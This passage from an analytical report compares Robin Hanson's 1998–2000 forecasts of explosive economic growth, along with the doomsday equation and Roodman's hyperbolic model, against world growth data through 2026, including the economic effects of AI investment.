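| CES, by growth in world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| CES, by doublings of the mode's own term | 2067, 2075 | 2120 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

The last two rows use the same data and fitted curves but different definitions of how long a mode lasts. That difference alone moves the projected dates from the late twentieth century, when no new mode appeared, to the late twenty-first.

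Three samples are also very few. Even if every speed-up is an independent draw from one distribution, as Hanson assumes, there is a 50% chance that a fourth draw will fall outside the range of the first three, whatever the distribution's shape. His method therefore gives a 50% chance that the next doubling time will be either shorter than 1.3 weeks or longer than 2.3 weeks, with no upper limit. By the same reasoning, it gives a 25% chance that the next mode will arrive after 2120.

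The close agreement of the three speed-ups is also partly a result of revision. The March draft that Finney quoted used older population estimates and had a different first mode, with a doubling time of 1.4 million years. Hunting, at 130,000 years, was only about ten times faster. A tenfold speed-up would have given a next doubling time of about seven months. By May, Hanson had replaced the prehistoric data and put brain growth at the start of the sequence, which changed the tenfold speed-up to a 150-fold one. He had reasons for both changes, but the fact that all three speed-ups imply a next doubling time of about two weeks looks less impressive given that an earlier draft had an exception.

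### The versions side by side

| Version | When | Next doubling time | How firmly Hanson put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List post, June 1998 | Within about 50 years | One month to four years | The economy "may transition" |
| September 1998, as he cited it | Median about 2025 | One to two years | "Large uncertainties" |
| 22 March 2000 | Within a century | Weeks | "We should expect" it |
| 12 April 2000 | Within a century | Weeks | "We are likely to see" it |
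| May 2000 | Sample dates from 1963 to 2162 | About two weeks in the model he preferred | "We may see" it |
| December 2000 | Within a century | Days | The data "weakly suggests" it |

Finney summarised the September 1998 version on the list that month. In his summary, the economy might start doubling every two years within a few decades, with a possibly even more dramatic change a few years after that. Hanson replied on 27 September that this was the strongest case he had heard for something like a "singularity", the transhumanists' word for a sudden and enormous acceleration of progress. He gave it "substantial credence", but wanted a theory of why growth should speed up.

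He then sketched one, in which growth was limited by how fast the labour force could grow, and uploads or AI would remove that limit. He wrote that it might be worth trying to formalise this, and three days later he announced his growth model to the list. The model was therefore partly an attempt to explain the extrapolation. Both gave doubling times of between one and two years, but this match was less of a coincidence than it looks in the finished paper.

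The 1998 forecasts were slower than those of 2000, probably because they came from a sum of exponentials. The sum in the March 2000 draft contains speed-ups of about 160, 15 and 4 times. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by these gives about five weeks, one year and four years, almost exactly the range in the June 1998 post. The two smaller speed-ups exist only because the sum requires an unexplained 58-year mode. The CES model treats that mode as part of a slow transition, so its forecast no longer includes the slower possibilities.

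Hanson's confidence fell during 2000, while the growth rate he predicted rose. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) told the list that "we should expect a dramatic transition" within a century if growth modes are comparable. Three weeks later he wrote that "we are likely to see" one, which he called "a fantastic and radical prediction, to be sure". By December he wrote only that a new mode "might appear".

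Hanson later kept the core of the forecast. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) repeated that the industrial transition was unfinished and that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, quoted by Econlib (2008), he wrote that growth might speed up 60- to 250-fold, and that an economy that doubles every 15 years would then double every week to every month. Those factors would shorten a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. They give roughly the published range only when applied to the six-year doubling time, which the world hasn't reached.

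### What the data up to 1900 would have predicted

Hanson tested his models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for the next hundred years with what happened.

| Model fitted to data up to 1900 | Predicted growth of world product, 1900–2000 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of four exponentials | 35-fold | 37-fold |
| CES combination of three | 22-fold | 37-fold |

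The sum-of-exponentials model did extremely well. The CES model fell 40% short, mainly because it put the industrial mode's takeover in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years estimated from the full data. Hanson concluded that timing estimates "seem less reliable than growth rate estimates".

This is a fair conclusion about the CES model, and he deserves credit for publishing a test in which his preferred model did worse. But the speeds look reliable only if one has already chosen the model. The sum and the CES combination fit the same history about equally well, yet the sampled doubling times for the next mode range from 1.3 weeks to four years, a factor of about 160.

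DeLong's adjustment also affects the comparison. If the extra fourfold growth since 1800 is spread evenly over two centuries, it doubles the twentieth century's growth, which would be about 18-fold without it. Without the adjustment, the models would also have given different forecasts, since they would have been fitted to different data. Hanson compared results from DeLong's unadjusted series in the March draft.

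A more basic limitation of the test is that industry had been growing for well over a century by 1900, so the models only had to continue a mode that was already in the data. Hanson's forecast is about a mode that nobody has seen yet. A closer test is to apply his rule to the previous transition, using the numbers in his own table. Speeding up farming by either of the two earlier factors gives a doubling time of about four to six years, close to the 6.3 he fitted for industry. But the predicted date is far too late. If farming's term had doubled 8.9 times while it was the largest, as hunting's did, industry would have taken over around AD 3200.

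So the rule gets the speed about right but misses the date by some 1,200 years. That is only about one and a third farming doublings, and an error of as many industrial doublings would be about eight years. This makes the dates of 2067 and 2075 look better than one might expect, but it is a single case, and it assumes the slow industrial transition that makes 2020 the starting point.

### How much the ancient figures matter

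Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traced the early population figures to their sources. Hanson's figure of 10,000 people at two million BC is a genetic estimate of the breeding population from which modern humans descend, and the total number of people alive could have been much larger. His figure of half a million for 750,000 BC comes from a 1984 calculation that seems to contain a mistake, because it assumes an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres and 0.28 people per square kilometre, which makes about 9.7 million people. When Roodman wrote to Kenneth Weiss, who had made the calculation, Weiss was quick to assume that there was an error.

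DeLong's income estimates also have problems. He measured how income and population growth moved together from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, and applied that relation to all earlier periods. But many countries were escaping from Malthusian conditions in the period he measured, so the relation is an odd one to apply to societies still in those conditions. Angus Maddison, the main authority on historical output, later estimated that average income fell slightly between AD 1 and 1000, from $467 to $453, while DeLong's method gives a rise from $404 to $494.

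These errors probably have little effect on Hanson's speeds, because his modes differ by factors of more than a hundred. If ten times as many people had been alive two million years ago, hunting would have doubled about every 370,000 years instead of every 224,000. The next doubling times implied by the two speed-ups that involve hunting would then change from 1.3 and 2.1 weeks to about 0.8 and 3.6 weeks. Bad data could matter more if it created or hid a mode. DeLong noted that estimates of population agree fairly well except around 5000 BC, when one differs from the rest by a factor of about eight, and that is when Hanson's farming mode takes over.

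### The doomsday equation

Other curves fit the same history, and the best known of them reached its end date in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over two thousand years. In its simplest form the curve is

N = K / (T − t)

where N is population, K a constant and T the date at which the formula gives an infinite number of people. Population doubles whenever the time left until T halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. They set T at Friday, 13 November 2026.

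*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the formula behind that date was based on 24 population estimates and implied that population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Actual population growth peaked in the 1960s, and the birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960.

The choice of November 13 was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fine print gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Even with the latest date this allows, the equation, starting from three billion people in 1960, predicts about 39 billion people today, when there are a little over eight billion.

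Von Foerster did not expect his "doomsday" prediction to come true. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that von Foerster proposed a "people-stat", a set of social or biological controls to keep population within bounds.

Hanson mentioned the paper in May 2000 as one of several "infamous warnings against taking one's model too literally". The hyperbola he fitted to his own data on world product went to infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, more than five times that of his exponentials.

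The warning applies to Hanson too. The doomsday equation fitted two thousand years of data and then gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993, a longer run of success on new data than most economic forecasts have. It failed because people chose to have fewer children, which no one could have predicted from the earlier figures. Hanson's exponentials have passed a similar test with the same kind of data, and could fail in a similar way.

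Cohen connects the two episodes. Hanson thanked him for comments on the paper and cited his 1995 book, in which Cohen considered and rejected a sum of exponentials as a model of world population, without fitting one.

### A hyperbola with random shocks

Several researchers have since fitted hyperbolas to output as well as population. Johansen and Sornette used DeLong's series and estimated a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted it as an abrupt change of regime rather than infinite output.

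Roodman built the most careful version. In a simplified form his equation is

growth rate of output = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is world product, s sets how strongly the economy reinvests in its own growth, and δ covers steady gains or losses such as depreciation. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster and the curve eventually reaches infinity. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so the growth rate rises by nearly half each time world product doubles. The random shocks feed into later growth, so a plague or an invention can shift the whole path, and the model gives a range of possible histories.

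| Data used | Median date at which output goes to infinity |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| Output since one million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since one million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred data, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| DeLong's figures since 10,000 BC, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
| Population only | 2175 |

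The fourth row is the most informative. An analyst using Roodman's model with data up to 2000 would have expected the explosion in 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moved the predicted date to 2047, 16 years later. With DeLong's figures, which Hanson mostly used, the predicted date would already have passed.

The model's errors are also systematic, as Roodman himself reported. World product was higher than the model predicts in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and growth since 1960 has fallen increasingly short of its predictions. Taken at face value, his preferred fit implies a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that no explosion ever happens. A probability that small mainly shows how little of the real uncertainty a fitted curve captures.

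He did not believe in infinite output either. He suggested that the model ignores both how people would adjust to such rapid change and the physical limits on energy and resources. When he added a natural resource that economic activity uses up, the model's economy took off and then collapsed to nothing. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable, in either direction, than the steady growth of the last two centuries suggests.

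A feedback loop could plausibly explain the acceleration. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output fed more people. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, but machines that do research could restore it. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* uses idea-based growth models to argue that AI could push world growth above 30% a year this century, but notes that growth at the economic frontier shows no sign of speeding up so far.

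### Sudden jumps or steady acceleration

In Hanson's modes, the growth rate stays constant for long periods and then jumps, while in Roodman's hyperbola it rises all the time, with some noise. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that the record before about 1500 is too poor to show a steady acceleration. As far as he could tell, the standard population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. The rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution is well established, but it could have been a single event with no long trend behind it.

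Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended steady acceleration in a comment under Garfinkel's post. He argued that three exponentials should fit the data much better than a hyperbola because they have many more adjustable numbers, yet they fit "terribly" for the period since 1500, where the data are best. He added that if growth accelerates at random moments, someone looking back will always find a few bursts to call revolutions.

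In their exchange, the evidence for acceleration within the farming era depended heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have multiplied about 13,000 times before AD 1. That is implausible, so growth must have sped up between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which fits a hyperbola but not Hanson's farming mode. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a believable hundredfold increase before AD 1, and most of the evidence for acceleration disappears. Christiano provisionally accepted that the data for AD 1 could be that wrong.

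Garfinkel thought that foraging, farming and industrial societies work so differently that jumps between them are easy to believe. He didn't expect the growth curve during a jump to be a neat combination of two exponentials. The spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas, for example, raised population after 1500 in a way that may never be repeated. His view supports the idea of separate modes but undermines the extrapolation, because if each transition had its own causes, there's little reason to treat the next one as another draw from the same distribution.

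In another comment on the post, Roodman complained that hardly anyone in this literature, including Hanson, measures quality of fit properly. Hanson reported the average size of his errors but didn't check whether the errors looked random. If a curve is too high for several centuries and then too low, it has the wrong shape, however small the average error. Hanson's main errors do come in waves of roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which he attributed to fluctuations his model left out.

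Roodman found it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and he took seriously the possibility that the episodes are over. But he noticed that Hanson's modes lead to the same absurdity as the hyperbola. If each mode is about 150 times faster than the last, the economy doubles every couple of hours in the mode after next and about every minute in the one after that. Each mode lasts only eight or nine doublings, so the whole infinite sequence would finish within months of the first two-week doubling. Hanson had acknowledged the difficulty in May 2000, when he wrote that even with a "slow" two-year doubling time, growth would probably run into fundamental physical limits within a few decades.

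Physical limits would stop the sequence, but they don't show whether its next step will happen. Christiano drew a more modest lesson from history: growth has sped up before, each time within a few doublings of the economy, and may or may not do so again soon. The data can support little more than this, which is a much weaker claim than a two-week doubling time in 2067.

A new growth mode might also begin with little warning. In Hanson's example, its effect first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value, for instance from 4% to 4.24%. The year before, the increase is less than 0.4%, too small for statisticians to detect. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040. If a transition followed this pattern, national accounts up to 2026 could not rule out one in the 2040s.

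## World growth since the forecasts

National accounts up to 2026 can test the growth rate Hanson treated as normal, the faster rate he thought industry was approaching, and the date of 2025. They can't rule out a jump in the 2040s.

After inflation, world product in 2026 is about 2.7 times what it was in 1998. It grew by an average of 3.6% a year, doubling about every 20 years. These figures combine three sets of estimates by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). DBnomics' *World* has yearly growth up to 2017, and the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) covers 2018 to 2024. The rates for 2025 (3.5%) and 2026 (3.1%, still a forecast) come from the October outlook, as reported in Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

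| Period | World growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2007 | 4.4% | 16 years |
| 2008–2017 | 3.4% | 21 years |
| 2018–2026 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| Whole period | 3.6% | 20 years |

In his 1998 growth model, Hanson assumed that the economy would grow 4.3% a year without machine intelligence, doubling every 16 years. This assumption was almost exactly right for nine years. The financial crisis, the pandemic and a long slowdown in China then reduced growth. China's economy grew 8.3% a year between 2008 and 2017 and about half as fast in 2026. World product is now about a fifth smaller than it would have been at a steady 4.3%.

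The IMF's headline rate adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, which gives fast-growing economies such as India more weight. At market exchange rates, the IMF's figures show growth of only 2.5% a year since 2008, a rate that doubles output in about 28 years. The World Bank, which also uses market exchange rates, forecast in June that growth would be 2.5% in 2026, the weakest year outside a recession in nearly two decades (Lichtenberg, 2026, *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*).

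The curve that Hanson preferred in May 2000 did much worse. In that model the economy is halfway through a slow shift to a doubling time of 6.3 years, so growth should have risen from about 4.9% in 1998 to 5.7% in 2026, and world product should have grown 4.4-fold. The data behind the curve include DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to measured growth. With that allowance, world product grew about 3.3-fold, still far less than the model predicted. The allowance also can't explain why growth slowed when the model predicted it would speed up.

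The projection Hanson cited in September 1998 gave about 2025 as the median date for the world economy to reach a doubling time of one to two years. Doubling in two years requires growth of 41% a year. World output was about $118 trillion in 2025, so it would have had to grow by about $49 trillion in 2026. In April the IMF expected it to grow by $8 trillion, partly from inflation.

### Why one technology rarely speeds up an economy

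In his June 1998 paper, Hanson had already given a reason to expect slow growth. He started from capital's supply and demand. Capital here means anything that helps make what people want, including a musician's skills, and saving means using capital to make more capital.

Technology determines which investment projects are possible. Investors take the best ones first and work down the list until the next project would return less than they demand. The return they demand depends mostly on their impatience and attitude to risk, which new inventions hardly affect. At low levels of saving, a slightly higher return persuades people to save much more. Better technology therefore mainly adds projects to the list and leaves returns about the same.

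Hanson argued that a few extremely profitable projects would not change this, because competition would use up the extra profit before anyone collected it. Nobody owns the right to make a new kind of car or software, so rivals start as soon as they expect an ordinary return, even if everyone would gain more by waiting. In the 1990s Microsoft had very attractive investments open to it because it dominated operating systems for personal computers. But many firms had raced for that position, and they spent more on the race because the position was so valuable. Spending on AI in 2026 looks a lot like another such race.

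An invention speeds up growth only if it improves even the worst project that investors still fund, which means it has to be useful almost everywhere.

Bottlenecks make this hard. Most production needs many inputs, and Hanson's list includes land, energy, raw materials, specialised workers, waste disposal, courts and regulatory approval. If electricity makes up 3% of a firm's costs, free electricity saves it 3%. An input that improves more slowly than the others eventually limits the whole process. In Hanson's example from computing, hardware got cheaper very fast, but training people who understood both computers and a particular business did not.

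Hanson used the same reasoning to argue that slower physical processes would still limit how fast the economy could grow. He was replying to some enthusiasts who thought that if most of the economy was basically computation, it would soon double as quickly as computing power did.

The AI boom has run into several items on his list. The Chinese newspaper China Securities Journal (中国证券报) reports in *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026) that, according to the IMF, spending on chips, data centres, power stations and cooling has pushed up demand for land, energy, building services and skilled labour. This has added to inflation before AI has brought any broad gain in productivity.

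So far the record supports Hanson. The internet and the smartphone, which are among the most widely useful inventions, reached most of the world after 1998, yet world growth slowed. It might have slowed more without them, but neither moved the economy into a faster growth mode.

AI could still be different, because skilled labour is one of the listed bottlenecks and a machine that could do any job would remove it. Such a machine could also train its replacements, handle paperwork and design power stations, but it would still need land, energy and materials. In the growth model Hanson published three months later, machines can supply labour and people can build more of every other kind of capital, so little is left to hold growth back. The June paper explains why an ordinary technology disappoints, but it doesn't settle whether machine intelligence would.

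### The savings indicator

Hanson turned the argument into a small model, with a number that should rise as fast growth approaches. It starts from the return investors demand:

r = p + a·g

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, p is the rate at which people discount the future, and a measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If people expect to be much better off in ten years, they need a higher return to give up something today.

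Hanson took p = 3% and a = 1, partly on evolutionary grounds. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should favour parents who value resources for a child one generation from now half as much as resources for themselves today. If a generation is 23 years, this implies a discount rate of 3% a year.

The model has two more equations:

r = i·A

g + n = s·A

A is the total return on investment, including benefits to other people, and i is the share of it that the investor keeps. Population grows at rate n, and s is the share of capital that goes into making more capital. Dividing one equation by the other removes A:

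s/i = (g + n)/r

The left side is the savings indicator. As it approaches 100%, growth explodes, provided population grows more slowly than 3% a year and investors keep less than the full return. If they kept all of it, i would be 1, and the indicator could reach 100% only if people consumed nothing.

| Year | Growth per person, g | Population growth, n | Return, r | Indicator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
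| 1750 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 13% | Hanson |
| 1825 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 34% | Hanson |
| 1905 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 50% | Hanson |
| 1995 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 68% | Hanson |
| 2024 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 59% | Own calculation |

The indicator had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1825. Hanson extended that trend and got nearly 100% around 2150. The same trend implies about 74% by 2024.

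The figure of 59% is this report's own calculation. FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World* shows output per person rising from $11,632 in 2023 to $11,852 in 2024, or 1.9%. Subtracting that from total growth of 2.9% leaves about 1% for population growth. Other data give slightly different results. According to NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*, output per person in 2025 was 10% above its level before the pandemic. That is growth of about 1.6% a year, which puts the indicator at 57%. Using the IMF's headline growth rate for 2025 puts it at 64%. All three figures are below the 1995 level.

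Nearly all of the fall comes from lower birth rates. If population were still growing 1.4% a year, the 2024 figure would be 67%, almost the same as in 1995. So the indicator gives no sign that the world is approaching fast growth, but it doesn't show that investment has become less productive either.

There is a deeper problem with the indicator. Hanson didn't measure saving or returns to get the historical series. He assumed p and a, and calculated everything else from g and n. The rise from 13% to 68% is therefore just the historical rise in growth rates, expressed on a different scale, and this scale makes a steady trend look explosive:

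| Indicator, with population growing 1% a year | Growth per person |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2% a year |
| 74% | 4.7% a year |
| 80% | 7% a year |
| 90% | 17% a year |
| 95% | 37% a year |
| 100% | Infinite |

The date of 2150 is the weakest part of an otherwise good paper, because drawing a straight line to 100% assumes the explosion that it appears to predict. On the same line, output per person should already be growing by nearly 5% a year, more than twice the actual rate. Hanson called the result "possible, though not obvious", and the argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on it. The appendix also has a mistake in its printed formula for growth per person, which gives 3.4% with the 1995 figures. That is the rate of total growth.

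The supply equation may be more useful for looking ahead. If investors expected output per person to grow 40% a year, they would demand a return of about 43%, since people about to become that much richer have little reason to save. Long-term borrowing costs have risen in the major advanced economies in 2026, but their governments can still borrow for decades at single-digit rates. Hanson's r is the return on risky capital, which is higher than a safe government's interest rate, but that gap is far too small to explain the difference. Unless lenders are making a very expensive mistake, they don't expect explosive growth during the life of these bonds.

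### Looking for a new mode inside the old one

In May 2000, Hanson suggested that a new growth mode "might be found in small quantities" well before it noticeably affects total growth. Farming populations, for example, grew for thousands of years before farming became the larger part of the economy. A new mode could be recognized by its speed, because a small new economy inside the old one should already be growing at roughly the rate the whole economy will later reach.

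The best candidate in 2026 is spending on AI chips. Epoch AI measured a 16-fold rise over the eleven quarters from early 2023 to late 2025, which is a doubling about every eight months.

| If spending kept doubling every eight months | Added to world output, as a share of the 2025 total |
|---|---|
| 2026 | About 0.4% |
| 2027 | About 1% |
| 2028 | About 2.7% |

At that pace, annual chip spending would exceed today's entire world product by early 2032, which obviously won't happen. Hanson warned that many things grow much faster than the economy for a while but "almost always slow down" as the size of the economy begins to limit them. Such a process very rarely changes the economy so deeply that total growth speeds up to match it.

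In the same text, Hanson found it "suggestive" that computer hardware had doubled every year or two for decades. But that growth was mostly in the amount of computing, and falling prices largely offset it in dollar terms. Computers and electronics were still less than 2% of the American economy in 2012. Spending on AI chips is a better sign of a new growth mode, because it has grown in dollars while each dollar bought more computing. But investors can fund that spending with savings from the rest of the economy, and a new mode would require AI to earn enough to pay for its own expansion.

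IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said in October that AI hardware and related technology make up more than a tenth of world trade in goods, 中国证券报 reported. The United States and China accounted for over three quarters of net imports of AI computing equipment in 2025, and they have built 57% of new data centres since 2024.

The effect on American growth is harder to see. The economy grew 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, and the IMF expects 2.3% in 2026. Total American investment, which includes houses and factories as well as data centres, grew 2.7% in 2025, and in April the IMF expected 3.8% for 2026. Investment is a little over a fifth of the economy, so it contributed about 0.6 percentage points of growth in 2025 and would add about 0.8 in 2026. AI's contribution could be larger, because spending on data centres may have grown while house-building shrank, or smaller, because imported chips count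 as another country's output.

Much of that output comes from Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips. Its economy grew 8.7% in 2025, and in the last quarter it was 12.4% larger than a year earlier. An economy growing 12.4% a year doubles in about six years, slightly faster than in the growth mode Hanson thought the whole world was approaching. But in April the IMF forecast that Taiwan's growth would slow to 5.2% in 2026 and 3.0% in 2027.

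Rapid growth in one country is weak evidence of a new mode of world growth. Guyana began pumping offshore oil in December 2019, and its economy grew more than fivefold in the next five years, including 63% in 2022 alone. It doubled about every two years, as fast as the slower end of the projection for 2025. But Guyana grew by selling one resource to a much larger world economy, and the world as a whole can't grow that way because it has no outside buyers.

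The AI boom probably adds a few tenths of a percentage point to world growth. The IMF credits strong AI investment with offsetting the energy shock from war in the Middle East (Lawder 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). Xinhua reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz would by itself have cut world growth by 0.9 points in 2026, but that extra oil production elsewhere, new shipping routes and stored oil reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. The war hides part of AI's effect, but even with the full 0.9 points added back, world growth would be 4.0%, slower than in a typical year before the financial crisis.

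The IMF also modelled a scenario in which AI investment pays off better than expected, with more building and earlier productivity gains. World product in this scenario is 0.6% higher by 2029 than in the IMF's main forecast, according to 中国证券报. That is about two months of ordinary growth. The IMF forecasts from recent experience, so it is unlikely to predict a new growth mode, and the scenario is better evidence of what economists consider optimistic than of what AI can do.

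Productivity is a better test than investment, because an investment boom can raise output for a few years even if the investments turn out badly. American output per hour has grown faster since late 2019 than in the previous twelve years, but the improvement began before the AI boom, and productivity grew faster still between 1998 and 2007. The IMF notes that AI clearly speeds up particular tasks but that its effect on economy-wide figures is still small.

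In May 2000, Hanson noted that some people were calling a recent small rise in American growth a "new industrial revolution", and pointed out that a real change of growth mode would be much larger. The dot-com boom had already peaked, and productivity growth later fell back, so those few good years were not the start of a new mode. The same could happen with AI if profits disappoint, and the IMF warns that investment might then fall sharply and bring down share prices.

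### What quiet years can rule out

World growth figures would show little sign of a sudden jump beforehand. In the simulation Hanson published in May 2000, growth that stood at 3.1% when the shift began would rise to about 3.11% in the first year and about 3.29% in the second. The IMF revised its forecast for 2026 by 0.1 percentage points between July and October, so a statistician would miss the first year's change and could easily dismiss the second's.

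A sector's effect on total growth depends on its size as well as how fast it grows. If a sector makes up a hundred-thousandth of the economy and grows tenfold in a year, it adds less than 0.01 percentage points to total growth. After four more years at that rate, it would be as large as the entire economy was at the start.

The absence of a jump by 2026 is therefore almost equally likely whether a jump is coming in 2045 or never. It does count against a jump that should probably have happened by now. Suppose someone in 1998 gave a 50% chance that the world would enter a fast mode within 50 years, with every year equally likely. Twenty-eight years have passed without it, which should lower the probability to about 31%. For the forecast of 2000, which allowed a century, the same calculation gives 43%, so neither forecast is close to being ruled out.

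Gradual acceleration is much easier to test because it should show up in every decade. Growth has instead fallen in each period since 1998. This is strong evidence against the slow approach to a 6.3-year doubling time and also counts against Roodman's hyperbola.

If years without a sudden jump in growth hardly count against a forecast of one, they can't support it either, so its probability has to rest on other evidence. Hanson based his forecast on three earlier speed-ups, two of them inferred from very uncertain prehistoric data. A better reason to take a jump seriously in 2026 is that AI can now do a growing share of paid work, and Hanson's growth model describes a mechanism by which that could speed up the whole economy.

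### The growth dates scored

| Forecast | Date or condition | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, June 1998: saving reaches its limit and growth becomes fast | Near 2150 | Date not yet reached |
| Hanson, June 1998: one new technology is unlikely to bring fast growth quickly | Unless it improves almost all capital | Borne out so far |
| Hanson, list post of June 1998: doubling in one month to four years | By about 2048 | Date not yet reached |
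| Projection cited by Hanson, September 1998: doubling in one to two years | Median about 2025 | Refuted |
| Hanson, September 1998: growth rises from 4.3% to about 45% a year | Once machines do most jobs | Condition not met |
| Hanson, May 2000: industry is speeding up towards a 6.3-year doubling time | Already under way | Refuted |
| Hanson, May 2000: doubling in weeks | Within a century | Date not yet reached |
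| Hanson, December 2000: doubling in days | Within a century | Date not yet reached |
| Johansen and Sornette, 2000: abrupt change of regime | 2052, give or take ten years | Date not yet reached |
| Roodman, 2020: output goes to infinity | Median 2047 | Date not yet reached |

Missing the 2025 date is only weak evidence against the method, because the date was a median. The failure of growth to approach a 6.3-year doubling time is more damaging, because Hanson divided that figure by about 150 to get the two-week doubling time. If the industrial economy's true doubling time is closer to 20 years, dividing by the same factor gives about seven weeks.

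The next date to come up is 2032, from the plain sum of exponentials, the model that did better at predicting the twentieth century.
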